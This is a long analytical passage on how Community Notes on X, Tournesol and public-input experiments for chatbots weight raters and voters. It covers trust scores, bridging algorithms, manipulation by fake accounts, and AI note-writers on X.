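Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has collected ratings from more than a million people, compared with the roughly 650 covered by the Stellar Community Fund's formula. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other contributors rate each note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. These notes appear directly beneath posts, including those by politicians. Scores based on contributors' records help determine who may write notes and whose ratings count.

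Twitter (now X) launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since introduced similar programmes. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors to its version, not the company, decide what the notes say and how to rate them.

### From rating to writing

A new contributor can rate notes but not write them. To join, a contributor needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*). These conditions make fake accounts slower and more expensive to create but don't rule them out.

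Every contributor starts with a Rating Impact of zero. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status that the note eventually receives. It falls when "a contributor rates a note opposite the status it later reaches", according to the rule quoted by Social Media Today. Twitter announced in 2022 that contributors could start writing notes once their score reached 5. The company applied the requirement to newcomers that September and to existing contributors in December, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, although a Writing Impact of 1 was enough for those who had joined earlier.

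Writing Impact reflects how other people rate a contributor's notes. Writers lose the right to submit new notes if at least three of their latest five end up as Not Helpful, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A positive score may also help a writer's notes reach raters, since an older page of Community Notes documentation lists it among the criteria for choosing which notes to show them. But *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 evaluation by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that writers' track records don't affect the rating queue, so X may have dropped that criterion.

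In 2026, Community Notes contributors still earned the right to write notes by rating notes accurately. R Street Institute calls this right the programme's only meaningful reward. It doesn't motivate people who don't want to write.

### The bridging model

A note's status comes from an algorithm that looks for agreement between people with different viewpoints. It treats Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0, and assumes that:

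rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these terms together by finding the values that best predict people's ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. It has no data on anyone's politics, but if two groups regularly rate the same notes in opposite ways, it assigns them viewpoints with opposite signs. When one group likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term in the equation accounts for the difference, and the note gets little credit for helpfulness.

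In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, X publishes a note if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40. Notes below −0.05 are labeled Not Helpful, and the rest stay labeled Needs More Ratings. X has since added refinements, such as separate calculations for some topics, so the helpfulness term no longer determines every note's status.

Suppose 100 people rate a note, 90 from camp A with a viewpoint of 1 and ten from camp B with a viewpoint of −1. The general average is 0.4, all the raters are equally generous, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. In every row of this table, 90 of the 100 raters find the note helpful and the others don't:

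| Helpful ratings from camp A | Helpful ratings from camp B | Note's helpfulness | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.10 | no |
| 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 0.32 | no |
| 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.50 | yes |

The result depends on who cast the ratings as well as how many there were, so the model does not satisfy anonymity. In this example each camp has half the influence, so a member of the smaller camp counts nine times as much as a member of the larger one. The justification is that under a simple count, the larger camp could publish whatever it liked.

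Another filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. According to R Street Institute, such a note can have dozens of mostly positive ratings and still remain in Needs More Ratings until people from the other side support it.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats people with few ratings as having a viewpoint near zero. A committed partisan who has just joined is therefore mistaken for a neutral judge, whose opinion is especially valuable to a system designed to find agreement across camps.

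### Whose ratings count

X deals with unreliable raters by calculating the notes' scores twice and dropping some people from the second round. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a documentation page from 2024 or earlier, gives the formula for a rater's helpfulness:

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of times the person marked an extremely abusive note as helpful. A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before its status was known, and the note later became Helpful or Not Helpful. These conditions stop people from building a good record by agreeing with statuses that are already known.

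The minimum score was 0.66. Someone with 15 matches from 20 valid ratings would pass with 0.75, but endorsing one abusive note would cut the score to 0.25.

People who write notes must also pass another test for their ratings to count in the second round. According to the documentation, the share of their notes that became Helpful, minus five times the share that became Not Helpful, must not be negative. A writer with ten sufficiently rated notes, four Helpful and one Not Helpful, would score −0.1. The second round would then exclude that writer's ratings of other people's notes, even if those ratings were excellent.

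The published rule either includes a person's ratings in the second round or excludes them, although the documentation describes this as giving good contributors more weight. Goyal and colleagues confirm that the underlying model gives raters equal influence over a note's estimated quality after accounting for their viewpoints.

### A few very active raters

Raters have equal influence on each note, but they can rate as many notes as they like, so those who rate more have more influence overall. Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings made by 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. About a fifth of raters supplied four fifths of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person contributes everything, was 0.78 overall. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and has been 0.79 since.

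The most active raters had the most polarised rating patterns. Nudo and colleagues inferred political leanings from 18 million ratings of notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts. For example, marking a critical note on a Democrat's post as helpful counted as a sign of leaning Republican. They measured how clearly raters formed two separate groups with a statistic on which anything above 2 indicates a real split. It rose from 2.80 among the least active tenth of raters to 4.17 among the most active tenth. Raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth leaned clearly Republican.

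This measure can make good judgment look like bias. If one party's supporters posted more falsehoods, a fair rater would approve more notes against that party and appear to favour the other. But a difference in falsehoods can't easily explain why the most active raters move further apart in both directions. They also keep returning to the same people's posts. A fitted curve levels off at about 430 different authors per rater, compared with 970 if raters had chosen posts at random.

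To find out how much the most active raters matter, Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without them. With all ratings included, 152,565 notes were Helpful. Removing just the ten most active raters caused 4,587 of those notes (3%) to lose that status, and 7,768 notes stopped being Not Helpful. Other runs removed larger groups, and removing the largest, the 10,000 most active raters, changed the set of Not Helpful notes the most. Of the notes that were Not Helpful in either that run or the full one, only 69% were Not Helpful in both. If the two sets were the same size, about 18% of the notes in each would be missing from the other.

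Nudo and colleagues conclude that the system is "structurally unstable", which is stronger than these results support. The 10,000 raters are about 0.8% of the total, not about 0.007% as the paper states, and they supplied a far larger share of the ratings. Deleting that many ratings would change the status of many notes near the threshold, whoever had supplied them. The study has no control run that removes the same number of ratings at random, so it can't separate the effect of losing these particular people from that of having fewer ratings. Still, several hundred published notes for each of the ten people is a lot of influence for a volunteer. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting each person's activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight, but either change would leave even more notes without enough ratings.

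Writing is concentrated too, with the top 1% of authors producing almost a third of all Helpful notes in 2024, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found evidence that getting a note published encourages people to keep writing. Most authors rarely get a note published, so the programme tends to keep the writers who already succeed.

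### Accurate notes and missing ones

The notes that do appear seem to be good. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate, a result cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which supporters of both parties trusted notes more than warning labels written by a platform. Both findings are compatible with the concentration of ratings, because the bridging rule can stop active partisans from publishing a bad note without the other side's support. The rule gives them much more power to block a good note. The accuracy of vaccine notes may also not carry over to breaking political news, since vaccines are covered by plenty of authoritative sources.

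The accuracy of published notes doesn't measure how many notes go unpublished or how late they appear. DiResta and two Indicator journalists reported in *Briefing* (2026) that 88% of all notes were still waiting for more ratings in October 2026, a share that had barely changed in three years. ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, found that only 10% of the widely shared false claims it examined about two American hurricanes in 2024 received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those attached after 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

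The requirement for agreement means that a group that prefers a false story can block a correction by withholding its support, even when the evidence is strong. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta describes claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claims began with a screenshot of changing figures on the Associated Press website. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed them. People and AI programs submitted notes, but none got through the rating process.

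### Does the score teach people to conform?

Rating Impact and rater helpfulness both reward agreement with a note's eventual status. X has no outside result to compare ratings with, whereas the Stellar fund can at least check whether a project launched. Someone who wants to write notes therefore has a reason to predict each note's status, rate to match it and skip contentious notes. Requiring people to rate before the status is known stops them from copying it, but they can still guess.

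Alimohammadi and colleagues represent this temptation as a weighted average:

rating given = w × own judgment + (1 − w) × expected verdict

A contributor who considers a note helpful (1) but expects it to fail (0) will rate it 0.5 if w is one half. If many people do the same, the algorithm measures their expectations as well as their opinions, and expecting a verdict can help bring it about. The model assumes that w is lower for controversial notes, where independent opinions would be most useful.

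They looked for such behaviour by comparing ratings from before and after October 2022, just after Rating Impact began. The share of raters in the smaller viewpoint group fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained in it moved towards the centre on average, although the reported ranges for the two periods overlap widely. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note suited their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller group's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among everyone else.

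All of this fits the conformity explanation, but other things changed at the same time. The company changed owners in October and began showing notes directly beneath posts in November. It had also relaxed the definition of a helpful note around the time the score appeared. Existing contributors also didn't need a score of 5 to write until December, so the 1,202 people weren't at risk of losing that right under the new rule for much of the period in which their behaviour changed.

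It is also unclear whether the change was bad. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could mean that people were suppressing honest disagreement, or that they had started to judge notes on their merits, as X wanted. Independent experts could help distinguish the two by checking the notes on which people changed their behaviour. The bridging rule gives some protection against pressure to conform, because a note normally needs support from both main groups to become Helpful, and a member of the smaller group doesn't have to side with the larger one to build a good record. Someone whose views fit neither group has less protection.

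A trial in which X randomly hid the score from some contributors would better test my reading of that evidence. Two research teams have instead proposed different ways to score raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint and how generously they usually rate, even if they disagree with the majority. In tests, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. Goyal and colleagues object to treating consistency as a sign of quality, because a partisan who approves every note from one side is extremely consistent. They would give more weight to people whose ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, follow the note quality that the model estimates from everyone's ratings.

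Their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on heavily rated notes, and it resisted simulated attacks better. But accuracy was measured against an estimate based on more ratings, not against the facts. The method would still penalise people who avoid a common mistake.

### AI writers have to earn admission too

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers connect AI programs that write notes. The programs can't rate notes, according to Analytics India Magazine, so they can't earn admission the way people do. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, had argued for this arrangement, in which both people and AI write notes but only people decide which notes to show.

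X instead judges each AI writer on its latest 50 trial notes. Miller and colleagues at X describe three tests:

- at least 95% of the notes must have working links
- software must classify at least 98% of them as free from harassment and abuse
- a model trained on past ratings must predict that enough of them would satisfy human raters

To pass the third test, at least 30% of the trial notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 later submitted notes for people to rate.

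Human ratings determine how many notes an AI writer can submit. Its hit rate is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful ones, divided by all its notes from the past 14 days, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Successful writers also get access to larger lists of posts that may need a note. The longest list requires at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over 90 days. Tying access to ratings encourages better notes, but it also shows established writers posts that newcomers' lists leave out.

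R Street Institute examined the first seven months, to March 2026. AI programs wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of the Helpful ones.

| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that became Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of notes with a verdict that became Helpful | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |
| "Not needed" as a reason, among Not Helpful ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

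AI writers did better than human writers in every main topic category, including politics, where 15.8% of their notes became Helpful, compared with 5.7% of notes by humans. But the comparison favours the AI writers, because they had passed an admission test for note quality and X gave them posts on which users had asked for a note. Their most common mistake was correcting things that needed no correction, such as a joke about a meme, which is a failure of judgment that better sources won't fix.

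The report also warned that a few unknown operators could come to control much of what users see, and said that small operators, often individuals, probably ran the most productive programs. Six months later, the main operator turned out to be X. DiResta and her co-authors found that six accounts running X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 55% of all Helpful notes in September 2026 and more than 90% of the notes submitted by AI. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review had found eight AI accounts writing only 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day.

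Miller and colleagues say that X's program uses only the public connection and must pass the same tests and meet the same quotas as any other program. They credit AI writers with an 86% increase in the daily number of Helpful notes. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI". Human raters can still reject any note, so they, not the company, make the final decision. But they can choose only from the notes they are shown, and in June 2026, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had Helpful notes only from AI.

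X's advantage seems to come more from the scale of its operation than from the quality of its notes. About 9% of the notes X submitted became Helpful, counting those the program later deleted. DiResta and her co-authors found that this rate was similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people. In June, X's six accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, of which roughly 3,600 became Helpful, or one in every 67. X can search its own posts and run its own models without paying the fees it charges outsiders. It has published the program's code, but a volunteer who copies it still has to pay for the drafts.

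In 2026 X also began asking human writers to "refine" notes that AI programs had proposed, according to Indicator. People who had to earn a score of 5 before they could write notes may now use that right to edit AI drafts.

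## Tournesol: trust scores that steer a recommendation algorithm

Tournesol is a research project that recommends YouTube videos based on its users' votes, and a trust score helps set how much each vote counts. Users compare videos and say which ones deserve a wider audience. Tournesol turns these comparisons into a score for each video and recommends the high scorers on its website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube's home page. Community Notes contributors, by contrast, can attach a correction to a post, but X's own algorithm still decides which posts people see.

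The project grew out of discussions at EPFL, a Swiss university. Its co-founder Lê Nguyên Hoang, who also makes science videos, said he and a few friends built it in their spare time because he was worried about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns (VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*). Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, since an attacker can feed it false judgments. They therefore wanted to know who supplied the judgments before using them.

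Since September 2023, Tournesol has run on Solidago, a system with six steps (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, *Solidago*, 2024). It computes each user's trust score, converts trust into voting rights, works out how each user would score the videos they compared, puts the users' scores on a common scale, combines them, and displays the result as a number between −100 and 100.

### Email addresses and vouches

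A Tournesol trust score is meant to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. It doesn't depend on expertise or on agreeing with other people's ratings, so contributors can't raise it by guessing the popular answer, which might work on Community Notes.

Users get the full trust score of 1 by confirming an email address at a domain where creating many fake accounts seems hard, such as EPFL's or the World Health Organization's. Gmail doesn't qualify because anyone can open several accounts there. Personal domains don't qualify either, because their owners can create as many addresses as they like.

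Everyone else depends on vouches. A user who vouches for someone confirms that the person is human and uses only one active account on the site. The formula for trust, called LipschiTrust, is:

trust of X = email trust + 0.8 × (the sum, over everyone who vouches for X, of that person's trust / (5 + the number of people he or she vouches for))

Email trust is 1 for a trusted address and 0 for any other, and the formula caps each user's total trust at 1. The calculation resembles PageRank with restarts limited to chosen seeds, because all trust originates with users who have trusted addresses. The main difference is the cap, which means that a celebrity with a thousand vouches has no more trust than a student with a trusted university address.

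The 5 in the formula represents five imaginary people whom every user vouches for. Without them, a fully trusted user's first vouch would be worth 0.8, and a second would cut it to 0.4, so people would hesitate to vouch for anyone else. With them, the first vouch is worth much less, 0.133, but a second cuts it only to 0.114.

| People a fully trusted user vouches for | Trust each one receives | Total trust passed on |
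|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.0076 | 0.76 |

A user with no trusted address needs eight vouches to reach full trust, even if everyone vouching for them is fully trusted and vouches for nobody else. If each of those people has vouched for ten people, the user needs 19 vouches.

The value of a trusted address is uncertain. The main text of the 2024 paper sets it at 1, but its simulations use 0.8. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, updated August 2023), an earlier account of the system, also uses 0.8. At that value, a person with a trusted address would need a couple of vouches to reach the maximum.

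### What one dishonest voucher can do

Hoang and colleagues prove that a Tournesol user's vouches can together add at most four times that user's own trust to the system's total, however many fake accounts the user creates.

The four comes from the 0.8 in the formula. A fully trusted attacker can pass on at most 0.8 in trust directly. The accounts that receive it can pass on at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64, and the next ones 0.512. The series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4. If the attacker vouches for 100 fake accounts that all vouch for one another, together they have about 3.2 in trust, or 0.032 each. A thousand fake accounts would have about 3.9 in total, so the attacker gains little by adding more after the first hundred.

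This improves considerably on the Stellar fund's trust bonus, which gives the full amount to everyone on a highly trusted member's list. It also limits the damage if someone steals a trusted user's password. But the limit applies to each trusted account separately, so someone who broke into a trusted university's email system could create a thousand addresses, each with full trust and the power to vouch. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues cited this risk as one reason to exclude ordinary email providers and personal domains from the list of trusted domains, but the risk remains for universities on the list.

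### A minimum vote for people without trust

Under the trust formula alone, someone with no trusted address and no vouches would have no vote. Tournesol's users wanted such people to count, so Solidago sets a minimum vote for each video and raises anyone with less trust to that minimum. The extra votes this adds can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated the video. Solidago sets the minimum as high as that limit allows, but never above 1.

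If ten fully trusted people and 100 untrusted ones rate a video publicly, the allowance is 2 + 1, or 3. Each untrusted rater gets 0.03 of a vote, and together they hold 3 of the 13 votes.

| Fully trusted raters | Untrusted raters | Vote of each untrusted rater | Untrusted share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 23% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.12 | 11% |
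| 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 100% |

Adding fake accounts beyond the first few gains an attacker nothing, because they share a fixed amount of voting power. But two real people without trusted addresses can each have a full vote if no other untrusted users rate the video. The rule is most lenient when a video has few raters, which leaves obscure videos poorly protected, as the last row shows.

Fake accounts can also combine the votes they get from vouches with those they get from the allowance. Suppose ten honest, fully trusted people have rated a video, and so have the attacker and the 100 fake accounts from the earlier example. The fake accounts get 3.2 votes from vouches and 3.4 from the allowance, and the attacker's own account has 1. The attacker, with a single trusted address, holds 7.6 of 17.6 votes, or 43%. With 100 honest, trusted raters, the attacker's share would be 14%. Tournesol's security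 therefore depends heavily on how many trusted people rate each video.

### From comparisons to a recommendation

To rate videos, a user picks two and moves a slider towards the one they think Tournesol should recommend more widely. The slider has 21 positions, from −10 to 10. Users can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. The designers preferred comparisons to star ratings because strict and lenient reviewers use stars differently. For example, a mathematics video whose viewers are all very rigorous could get fewer stars for reliability than a sloppier video on another subject.

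Solidago converts a user's comparisons into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to those used to rate chess players. The bigger the gap between two videos' scores, the stronger the user's predicted preference for the higher-scoring one. Scores from different users aren't comparable, since one person may compare only excellent documentaries and another only bad ones.

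To fix this, the system picks the users who have compared the most videos, up to 100 of them, and adjusts everyone else's scores to match their scale. This gives them influence beyond their voting rights. They need a trust score of only 0.1, which a user can get from a single vouch by a fully trusted user who vouches for no more than three people. Hoang and colleagues said they had put accuracy ahead of security here because the scaling didn't seem too critical.

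The system then combines the users' scores by voting weight, aiming for the 20th percentile rather than the average. This is the level that about four fifths of the votes reach or exceed. If there are few votes, the system pulls the result towards zero. A video that nearly everyone considers good therefore scores higher than one that half the voters love and half hate. Community Notes also favours agreement, but specifically between people who usually disagree, whereas Tournesol's rule doesn't depend on who the voters are.

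Using the 20th percentile makes it hard to promote a bad video but fairly easy to block a good one. In the example with ten trusted raters and 100 untrusted ones, the untrusted accounts have 23% of the votes. If they all give the video a terrible score, the 20th percentile falls among their scores, and Tournesol won't recommend the video no matter how much the trusted raters like it. A company could suppress a critical documentary this way without any trusted addresses. Untrusted accounts can block a video like this unless at least 14 fully trusted people have rated it.

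Few videos seem to get that much attention. Tournesol had scores for more than 35,000 videos by September 2024, but Hoang and colleagues found 484 in the public data with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. Keeping untrusted votes below a fifth of the total on every video would be a simple precaution, but it would also reduce the influence of real people without trusted addresses.

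Tournesol recommends a video only if its displayed score is at least 20. Each full vote can move the score by at most 0.1 before the system converts it to the displayed scale:

displayed score = 100x / √(1 + x²)

Two full votes give an x of at most 0.2 and a displayed score of at most 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that at least three contributors must support a video before Tournesol can recommend it. But one person could own all three accounts. The allowance gives two untrusted accounts a full vote each, so someone with one trusted address and two throwaway accounts has three votes. By the same calculation, that is enough for a score of 28.7. The real requirement may be higher, because the calculation leaves out the effect of aiming for the 20th percentile.

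### The price of rating in private

Users can rate a video privately, which keeps the rating out of the public dataset but halves its weight. Hoang and colleagues offer privacy because people may face retaliation for supporting a video that criticises a government, an employer or a colleague. They give private ratings less weight because outsiders can't check them for signs of an attack.

The people who know most about a subject sometimes need privacy. Suppose a video describes unsafe conditions at a factory. Ten employees know that it's accurate and privately give it high ratings, while ten of the company's managers publicly give it low ones. If all 20 are fully trusted, the managers have 10 votes and the employees have 5, because private ratings count half as much. A secret ballot in a public election protects voters without reducing the weight of their votes.

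Halving the weight of private ratings isn't a very precise defence either. A fully trusted user who rates privately gets half a vote, while a stranger who rates publicly may get a whole one on a video with few raters. Tournesol could count private ratings from fully trusted accounts in full and have an independent auditor check a random sample. This would work only if users trusted the auditor to keep the sampled ratings secret.

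A private rating may not stay completely private. The system does not use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to published results to hide any one person's contribution. Someone could download the public ratings for a little-watched video, recompute its score from those alone, and compare the result with the published score to try to infer the private ratings. This would be harder for a popular video.

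### Tests on simulated and real users

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 videos, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Trustworthy users had broadly similar tastes, while untrustworthy ones vouched for each other and wanted the opposite of what most trustworthy users favoured. The researchers varied the share of trustworthy users from 1% to 100% and measured how closely the final scores matched the true ones.

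As expected, the correlation rose with the share of trustworthy users. With Tournesol's limit of 0.1 per vote, it stayed positive even when most users were untrustworthy (the paper says "trustworthy" here, but seems to mean the opposite). When most users were honest, looser limits gave more accurate scores, so the protection reduces accuracy even when nobody is attacking.

The simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted address was honest, so it couldn't show what happens when a trusted user turns dishonest or somebody hacks a university's email. The simulated attackers only reversed the true scores. A real attacker might behave well on most videos and save the fake accounts for the few that mattered, such as those about an election.

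In another test, the simulated users tended to rate videos they already liked. This made the final scores less accurate, especially when the system adjusted users' scales too little. Tournesol has this problem too, because people there mostly rate good videos. The system allows for it by assuming that only 15% of rated videos are worse than a random YouTube video.

The researchers also ranked the 484 well-rated videos using different percentiles. The videos that fell furthest in the ranking were political or dealt with polarising topics such as eating meat. A rule that favours consensus should have this effect, but it can't distinguish a misleading video from an accurate one that many people dislike. If a fifth of the votes come from people who reject the evidence on a topic, good videos about it will rank poorly.

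There is little evidence on users' experience. The researchers did not survey users, but they report that several active users thought the new system interpreted their ratings much better. They also say experiments are still needed to find out whether Tournesol changes what people watch.

### A small and probably unusual electorate

In August 2023 Tournesol had about 137,000 comparisons from more than 7,000 contributors, with over 2,000 new comparisons each week. By late September 2024 it had more than 190,000 comparisons and over 10,000 active users. That is an increase of fewer than 1,000 comparisons a week, so contributions had probably slowed, though the totals are rounded. The average was about 19 comparisons per user, but most users had probably made fewer, since a few people did most of the rating in the 2021 data.

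Tournesol was still maintaining its software in 2026 and updated its Firefox extension on 7 May. The extension's page in the Firefox store has shown 1,968 users. For Chrome, *Tournesol Extension*, a page on the unofficial tracking site Chromeboard, lists more than 4,000 users for a version dated February. These figures exclude people who only use the website, but they suggest that a few thousand people see Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube. With so few users, manipulating it offers little reward, so a lack of known attacks would be weak evidence of how well it would resist manipulation at YouTube's scale.

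Hoang and colleagues expected in 2021 that young, technically minded men would be overrepresented among contributors, and in 2024 they still suspected "large biases". They gave no breakdown by age, sex or country, so readers can't tell how large any biases are.

The researchers have considered correcting them with unequal weights. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues were exploring stronger voting rights for members of underrepresented groups, and for experts on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. The 2024 paper suggests predicting how people who don't take part would have voted, which resembles Brennan's simulated oracle but has no knowledge quiz. But the researchers recognise that if a group gets extra weight, attackers will claim to belong to it. Checking those claims would require far more personal information than an email address.

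### Who is left out

The researchers wrote in 2021 that relying on institutional email "excludes most potential contributors from participating", and Hoang and colleagues later called it "very exclusive". A professor or student at a listed university can get full trust in a minute, but a farmer, a retired nurse or a self-employed plumber probably can't. In practice the rule resembles Mill's extra votes for graduates, though it isn't meant to reward education. It also raises Estlund's worry that the favoured group may share biases nobody has measured.

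Their main answer is vouching, which gives outsiders a way in, but only if a chain of vouches connects them to someone with a trusted address. If the plumber's friends are all in the same position, they can't create any trust by vouching for each other. A researcher who joins with a private address can ask colleagues to vouch. Vouching therefore works best for people who are already close to the institutions on the list.

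Every rater gets a minimum vote, but it's worth least on popular videos, where many untrusted raters share the allowance. In the example with 100 untrusted raters, a professor's vote counts 33 times as much as the plumber's. If all 100 are real people, they make up 91% of the raters but hold 23% of the votes. The formula can't detect this large-scale false exclusion because it treats 100 plumbers exactly like 100 bots.

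The designers rejected the obvious alternatives because requiring a deposit or computing power would favour the rich, and they consider proof of personhood very hard to provide at scale. Tournesol could still reduce the harm by making vouches stronger. With two imaginary vouches instead of five, a first vouch from a fully trusted user would be worth 0.27 rather than 0.13, and four such vouches would be enough for full trust. The proven limit on a dishonest voucher would still be four, because it depends only on the 0.8, but an attacker would need fewer fake accounts to approach it.

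The list of domains also matters more than any number in the formula, because adding a large trade union or a national postal service that gives each person one address could bring in thousands of people at full weight. Tournesol's managers decide which domains to add, and they publish the list. Hoang and colleagues say future work should find a secure way for the community to govern it. But if contributors voted on new domains with their current voting rights, people from institutions already on the list would have most of the say over which others joined.

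## Votes on how chatbots behave, and votes cast by AI agents

Tournesol's contributors vote on what an algorithm recommends. Companies that build chatbots mostly decide how they should behave, but researchers have tried letting the public vote on it, in one case with deliberately unequal voting power. Companies also score the paid raters whose preferences train chatbots. Some designers want AI systems to hold power or cast votes on people's behalf.

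### Inclusive.AI's four ways of voting

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues describe an experiment on their voting platform, Inclusive.AI, which OpenAI supported with a grant. They asked 114 American users of generative AI how a model should describe a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed GPT-4's description with a chatbot and then with each other. They had 48 hours to vote on four options: keep the current model, give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

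The platform randomly assigned people to four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, in which 4 tokens gave 2 votes. The other two used weighted voting, in which each token counted as one vote and people could split their tokens between options. In one group of each pair, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other, a fifth of the participants received four fifths of the tokens, to imitate the advantage of early adopters. These participants hadn't earned their extra tokens, so the experiment tested reactions to unequal power but did not test a trust score.

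In a group of 30, each of the six favoured people would have 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. If everyone spent all their tokens on one option, those six would cast 80% of the votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting they would cast half, because 16 times the tokens gives only four times the votes.

| Group | Current model | More facts | User feedback | Emotions | Rating of the process (out of 5) |
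|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 split | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 split | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

The percentages are the average share of tokens that participants gave each option. All four groups ranked the options in the same order, so the table doesn't support Sharma and colleagues' claim that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The averages give every participant the same weight, however many tokens they had, so they describe preferences and not the result of the vote. Without the actual tallies, it's impossible to tell whether the few participants with more tokens changed the result.

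The evidence about perceptions is better. People with equal tokens rated political equality about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale than people with unequal tokens. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each reduced worries about unexpected outcomes by 0.4 to 0.5 points, but the survey had 19 such questions, so a couple of effects that size could be due to chance. The highest overall rating came from a group with unequal tokens, which suggests people can notice inequality without liking the process any less.

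Sharma and colleagues also say that quadratic voting gave marginalised people much more influence than one person, one vote would have. None of the four groups used one person, one vote, so the experiment can't support that claim. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result, and the experiment didn't oblige OpenAI to do so.

### Public input at the laboratories

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, went further by training a model on the public's answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The organisers looked for people with some familiarity with AI, a mild restriction on who could take part, but they didn't score participants or give anyone extra votes.

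The organisers favoured principles that appealed to both of the main opinion groups among voters. They scored each principle by roughly multiplying the two groups' levels of support. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100. A principle backed by 90% of the first group and 20% of the second has 83% support overall but scores only 0.18. One backed by 70% of each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher. As in Community Notes, a member of the smaller group can therefore have more influence on the result than a member of the larger one, even though everyone casts the same kind of vote.

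Anthropic found that the resulting model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias on a standard test. The company kept control of its main product, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the list it used to train Claude 3. Anthropic's long constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is the company's own document.

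Since then, laboratories have mostly consulted the public without giving it a binding vote. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour, and changed some of them in response. Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question more than 80,000 users. Companies can learn what people want from these exercises, but they choose the questions and decide which answers to act on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on blockchains and AI, concludes that researchers have explored community governance of AI alignment but nobody has put it into practice. Token voting does, however, help decide how to distribute rewards on Bittensor, a network for training AI models.

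### Scoring the people who train chatbots

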